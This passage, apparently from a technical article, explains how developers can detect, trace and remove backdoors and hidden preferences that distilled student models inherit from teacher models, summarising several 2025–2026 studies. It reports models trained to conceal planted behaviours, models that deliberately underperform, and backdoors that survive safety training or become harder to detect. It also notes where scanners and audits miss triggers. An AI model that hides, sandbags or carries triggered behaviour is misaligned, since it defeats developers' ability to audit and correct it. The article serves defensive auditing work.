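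They advise auditors to compare teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger, with other strings and with neither. They also suggest trying several trigger positions and training a student on the same prompts without the teacher. This advice is most useful once someone suspects a particular trigger. Ordinary testing may provide the first hint, because some of the students also gave the fixed refusal when nothing had been added to the prompt. Qwen students trained with randomly placed triggers did so 12 per cent of the time, so a tester would probably see it within 24 prompts. Llama students trained with the trigger at the end did so only 0.1 per cent of the time, so the same test would take about 3,000 prompts. Even then, a tester could easily mistake a stray refusal for ordinary caution.

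The experiment's main comparisons covered one trigger string, one refusal and students with at most 1 billion parameters. In an extra test with Qwen that used a whole sentence as the trigger, students still refused at least 95 per cent of prompts containing it, but refusals of prompts with other added sentences rose from 45 to 56 per cent.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

A developer can't test every possible trigger phrase, but may be able to extract some candidates from the student. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings and looks for recurring fragments. It then adds each fragment to ordinary prompts.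 A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and very different from the usual ones, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, since part of it is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But the experiments covered fixed triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. The method may also work poorly on distilled students, because a student that learned a backdoor from a teacher's probabilities, without seeing a triggered example, has no such example to repeat.

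Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for unusual processing instead of memorised text. They train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then run both models on a much wider collection and rank the prompts by how far the activations still differ. The reference model was never trained on the trigger, so it fails to match the suspect on prompts that contain the trigger and on prompts with related meanings. If several of the top-ranked prompts are about the same novel, for example, an investigator can look for a trigger related to it.

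Haselhorst and colleagues used a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant prompts are near the top. For eight backdoored models, the first ten places scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. A developer with a narrower collection would do worse. They also tried the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger depended on meaning, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

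### Asking the student about itself

Asking the student directly about its favourite things or loyalties is easy. In the Phantom Transfer audits, such questions could raise suspicion about an ordinary preference but seldom exposed a backdoored one. The questions also need to be broad, because a developer who checks only the teacher's known favourite might miss a change in a related preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald.

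Extra training can make a model better at describing itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one small LoRA adapter that made all the copies describe their behaviour when asked. A developer can attach this adapter to a new model with the same base. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models correctly described their behaviour at least once. The adapter also revealed that seven of nine other models had learned to comply with encrypted harmful requests, although the encrypted training data would have looked like nonsense to a reader.

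The adapter can also produce false positives. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of answers from two models that did underperform deliberately, and in 15.8 per cent of answers from similar models that did not. It described behaviours that were already in the base model only 8 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when fine-tuning had added the same behaviours.

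Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that on some models this adapter never gave the right answer and reported a wrong behaviour more than 95 per cent of the time. They instead trained a separate adapter for each model under test. Their method compares the model's activations on its own training data with those on neutral text, then strengthens the difference while the model answers questions about itself. The method roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours.

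A student model's developer has the training data this method needs. But Kutsyk and Zieliński used narrow datasets, usually with the planted behaviour in at least 30 per cent of the examples. In a pool of 100,000 varied answers with 500 bad ones, the same comparison might mostly pick up ordinary skills.

### Automated audits

An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, follows up suspicious answers and proposes explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including flattery, a bias towards Russian interests and inventing references. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour and trained every version not to confess. Their agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right, which is a lenient standard when a developer doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

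The agent did best with a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of text outside the usual chat format. The most effective tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Distillation is closer to the other training method, in which a model learns from sample conversations. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across the tools, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points.

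Some tools made the agent perform worse, because it followed false leads or failed to recognise good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a separate auditing exercise in 2025 in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Shenoy and colleagues report that in another exercise that year, ten detection methods failed to reliably identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

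### Making a hidden change visible

The student's developer has an advantage over the buyer of a finished model because the developer normally has both the student and its base model. Several methods are designed to isolate what training changed.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated this change into words, or added an enlarged version of it back into the model, the subject of the fine-tuning often became obvious. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, an agent identified the preference from these results without asking the model any questions.

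The researchers suspect the traces come from training on data that all have something in common. When they mixed in unrelated text equal to a tenth of the original data, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agents scored no higher on average than they would have for naming only the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The traces might therefore be easy to read in a student trained on narrow coding data, but not in one trained on four teachers' varied answers.

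Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, amplify a hidden preference until it appears in the text. If S is the student and S₀ its base model, the change that interests them is

Δ(y, x) = log S(y | x) − log S₀(y | x)

for prompt x and answer y. Part of this change is the preference, which pushes in the same direction on many prompts, and the rest is a mixture of small, scattered changes that can keep the preference from showing. The developer freezes the base model and attaches a short trainable prefix, a set of internal numbers that takes the place of about 16 tokens. They then train only the prefix to imitate the student on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The prefix is too small to copy everything, so it mostly learns the consistent part, and the base model with the prefix attached expresses the preference much more openly than the student did.

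The researchers used the auditing tool Petri, with instructions written for finding hidden preferences, to test students that had a hidden preference for owls or for a brand of soft drink. On Llama, Petri found the owl preference in 37 per cent of sessions before amplification and 70 per cent afterwards, and the brand preference in 33 per cent before and 100 per cent afterwards. On Qwen, the rates rose from 12 to 40 per cent for owls and from 8 to 47 per cent for the brand. Using a larger adapter or a full copy of the student mostly didn't help, probably because it also learned to conceal the preference.

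Conditions favoured the method because the students had learned their preferences from a teacher's system prompt, which acts on a model much as the trained prefix does. Talaei and colleagues caution that the method may work less well on backdoors, which may not produce one consistent change. The most consistent change in a distilled student might also be a harmless change in writing style.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a method that identifies a hidden trait from the weight update of a student trained with LoRA. The method compares the update with directions for individual words in the base model, without needing the training data or an extra model.

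The table lists the access each main method needs and its headline result. The tests used different models and standards, so the success rates are not comparable between rows.

| Method | Access needed | Success against planted behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Student's weights | 36 of 41 models with one fixed output and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code; no false alarms on 13 clean models |
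| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Student's weights and a clean reference model, possibly from another family | Relevant prompts ranked far above chance for all eight backdoored models |
| Auditing agent (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Chat access; the best tool also needs control of the prompt format | 35.5% by chatting alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| General self-report adapter (Shenoy and colleagues) | Student's weights and hundreds of models trained from the same base | 59% with the AuditBench agent |
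| Self-report adapter for one model (Kutsyk and Zieliński) | Student's weights and training data | Some correct reports for all seven behaviours |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Weights of student and base model | Broad subject identified for 91% of 33 models, against 39% by chatting |
| Amplifying prefix (Talaei and colleagues) | Student's probabilities and the base model's weights | 70–100% of sessions on Llama, 40–47% on Qwen |

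### Recording where every example came from

Once a test finds a fault, the developer needs to know which data caused it. This is much easier with a record for every training example. The record should give the teacher, its exact version, the supplier and account, and the date. It should also include the full prompt, the seed text and its origin, and any changes a filter or paraphraser made later. The date and account matter because a provider can alter a model or its answers partway through a project.

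Searching the training data may be enough to trace a visible fault. If 500 answers name the invented shop and the records show that they all came from teacher D, the fault can be traced to D without retraining any models. If the answers came from all four teachers but used pages from one website, the site is the more likely source.

Records can't reveal that a reseller substituted one model for another, or that teacher C had learned from D. A statistical test might help detect the link between C and D. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) tested whether a Llama model had learned from a particular Qwen teacher, using 50 distilled and 50 independent models for comparison. A score based on one example was only slightly informative, but combining the scores from 500 examples separated the distilled models from the independent ones perfectly. The test was small and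 used only one teacher, but the approach could help a developer decide whether to count C and D as one source.

### Leaving out one teacher at a time

Some faults aren't visible in any answer, so the developer has to find their source by experiment. The developer can train several small students on the pool, leaving out a different teacher's data each time, and test each student for the fault.

Each teacher supplies 625 shopping answers, and 500 of D's contain the advert. A student that reproduces this data faithfully therefore recommends the shop in 20 per cent of its shopping answers. The table shows how that rate changes when the developer leaves teachers out, and what happens if C has the same fault as D.

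| Data used | Expected advert rate if only D is faulty | Expected advert rate if C and D are both faulty |
|---|---|---|
| All four teachers | 20% | 40% |
| Without A | 27% | 53% |
| Without B | 27% | 53% |
| Without C | 27% | 27% |
| Without D | 0% | 27% |
| Without C and D | 0% | 0% |

If only teacher D is faulty, leaving it out removes the advert, while leaving out an honest teacher makes the advert more common. If C and D share the fault, leaving out just one teacher never removes the advert. But the advert becomes less common when either C or D is left out and more common when A or B is, so the developer knows to remove both C and D. About 200 shopping questions per student would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 40 per cent from one of 27 per cent.

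Backdoors are harder to trace because they may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Suppose a student learns a backdoor from 250 poisoned examples but not from 150. If teachers C and D supply 500 each, a student trained on any three of the four teachers still learns the backdoor in full, so no single teacher appears responsible. Training a separate student on each teacher reveals the sources, since only the students of C and D will have the backdoor.

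Single-teacher students can also mislead. If C and D supply 150 poisoned examples each, neither teacher's examples produce the backdoor alone, but the combined 300 do. Leaving out either C or D removes the backdoor, which helps trace it to those two teachers. A developer with four teachers should therefore train nine students: four on one teacher each, four with one teacher left out, and one on everything. Together they train on 500,000 examples, five times the size of the pool.

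If students trained on each teacher alone all have the fault, the developer should look for something the teachers share. One way is to group the records by website or prompt set and retrain with one group left out at a time. Training a student on the same prompts with trusted answers, as Sumit and colleagues did, helps show whether the teachers contributed to the fault.

The small students must be able to learn the fault, so the developer should first confirm that a small student trained on the whole pool shows it. For a subliminal trait, the small students should share the original student's base model. Each set-up also needs several training runs. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, three students of the same Qwen teacher differed only in which prompts contained the trigger and in the order of training, yet their selectivities were 0.42, 0.45 and 0.66. If the fault is a backdoor, the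 developer needs to know a working trigger to measure it.

### Repairing the student

Deleting bad examples from the training file doesn't change a student that has already learned from them, so the developer has to train again on the cleaned data. If the fault is visible and confined to one subject, such as D's shopping advice, they can drop all of D's answers on that subject and keep its mathematics answers. If the fault is a backdoor or a hidden trait, they should drop everything from D, because any of its answers may carry part of the signal.

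The new training run should start from the base model, or from a saved version of the student that predates any data from the faulty source. Starting from the faulty student, or using it to teach its replacement, risks keeping the fault. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), hidden traits that reached the first student in a line weakened only slowly in later students. If the base model shows the fault, the developer needs a different one.

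Further fine-tuning takes less compute than a restart, and it may be enough for a mild bias that appears on ordinary prompts, where the developer can measure the result. It works poorly against a backdoor, because training corrects the student's behavior on the training prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, training does little to change how the student responds to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

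Hidden preferences can also survive further training. When Talaei and colleagues took a student that preferred owls and trained it further in mathematics, its score rose from 68.5 to 78.5 per cent, but the rate at which it named owls fell only from 94 to 92 per cent.

Training against the visible signs of a fault can make matters worse by hiding the fault without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models not to confess their planted behaviours, and the models admitted to them much less often but still showed them. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite research by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies for misalignment failed to remove it in particular contexts. A developer who fine-tunes a student on the prompts that exposed a fault, then tests it on the same prompts, may be measuring only how well the student has learned to pass that test.

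Editing the model's internals is more precise, but it requires knowing which parts to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features did stop it. The researchers knew the trigger and the behaviour in advance. Inoculation prompting, a preventive method, adds an instruction expressing the unwanted trait to the training examples. Such methods also depend on knowing which trait to prevent, as Egan and colleagues note.

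After any repair, the developer should repeat the tests with prompts that were not used to find or fix the fault. If the fault was a backdoor, the tests should include the known trigger and variations on it, placed at several positions in the prompt.
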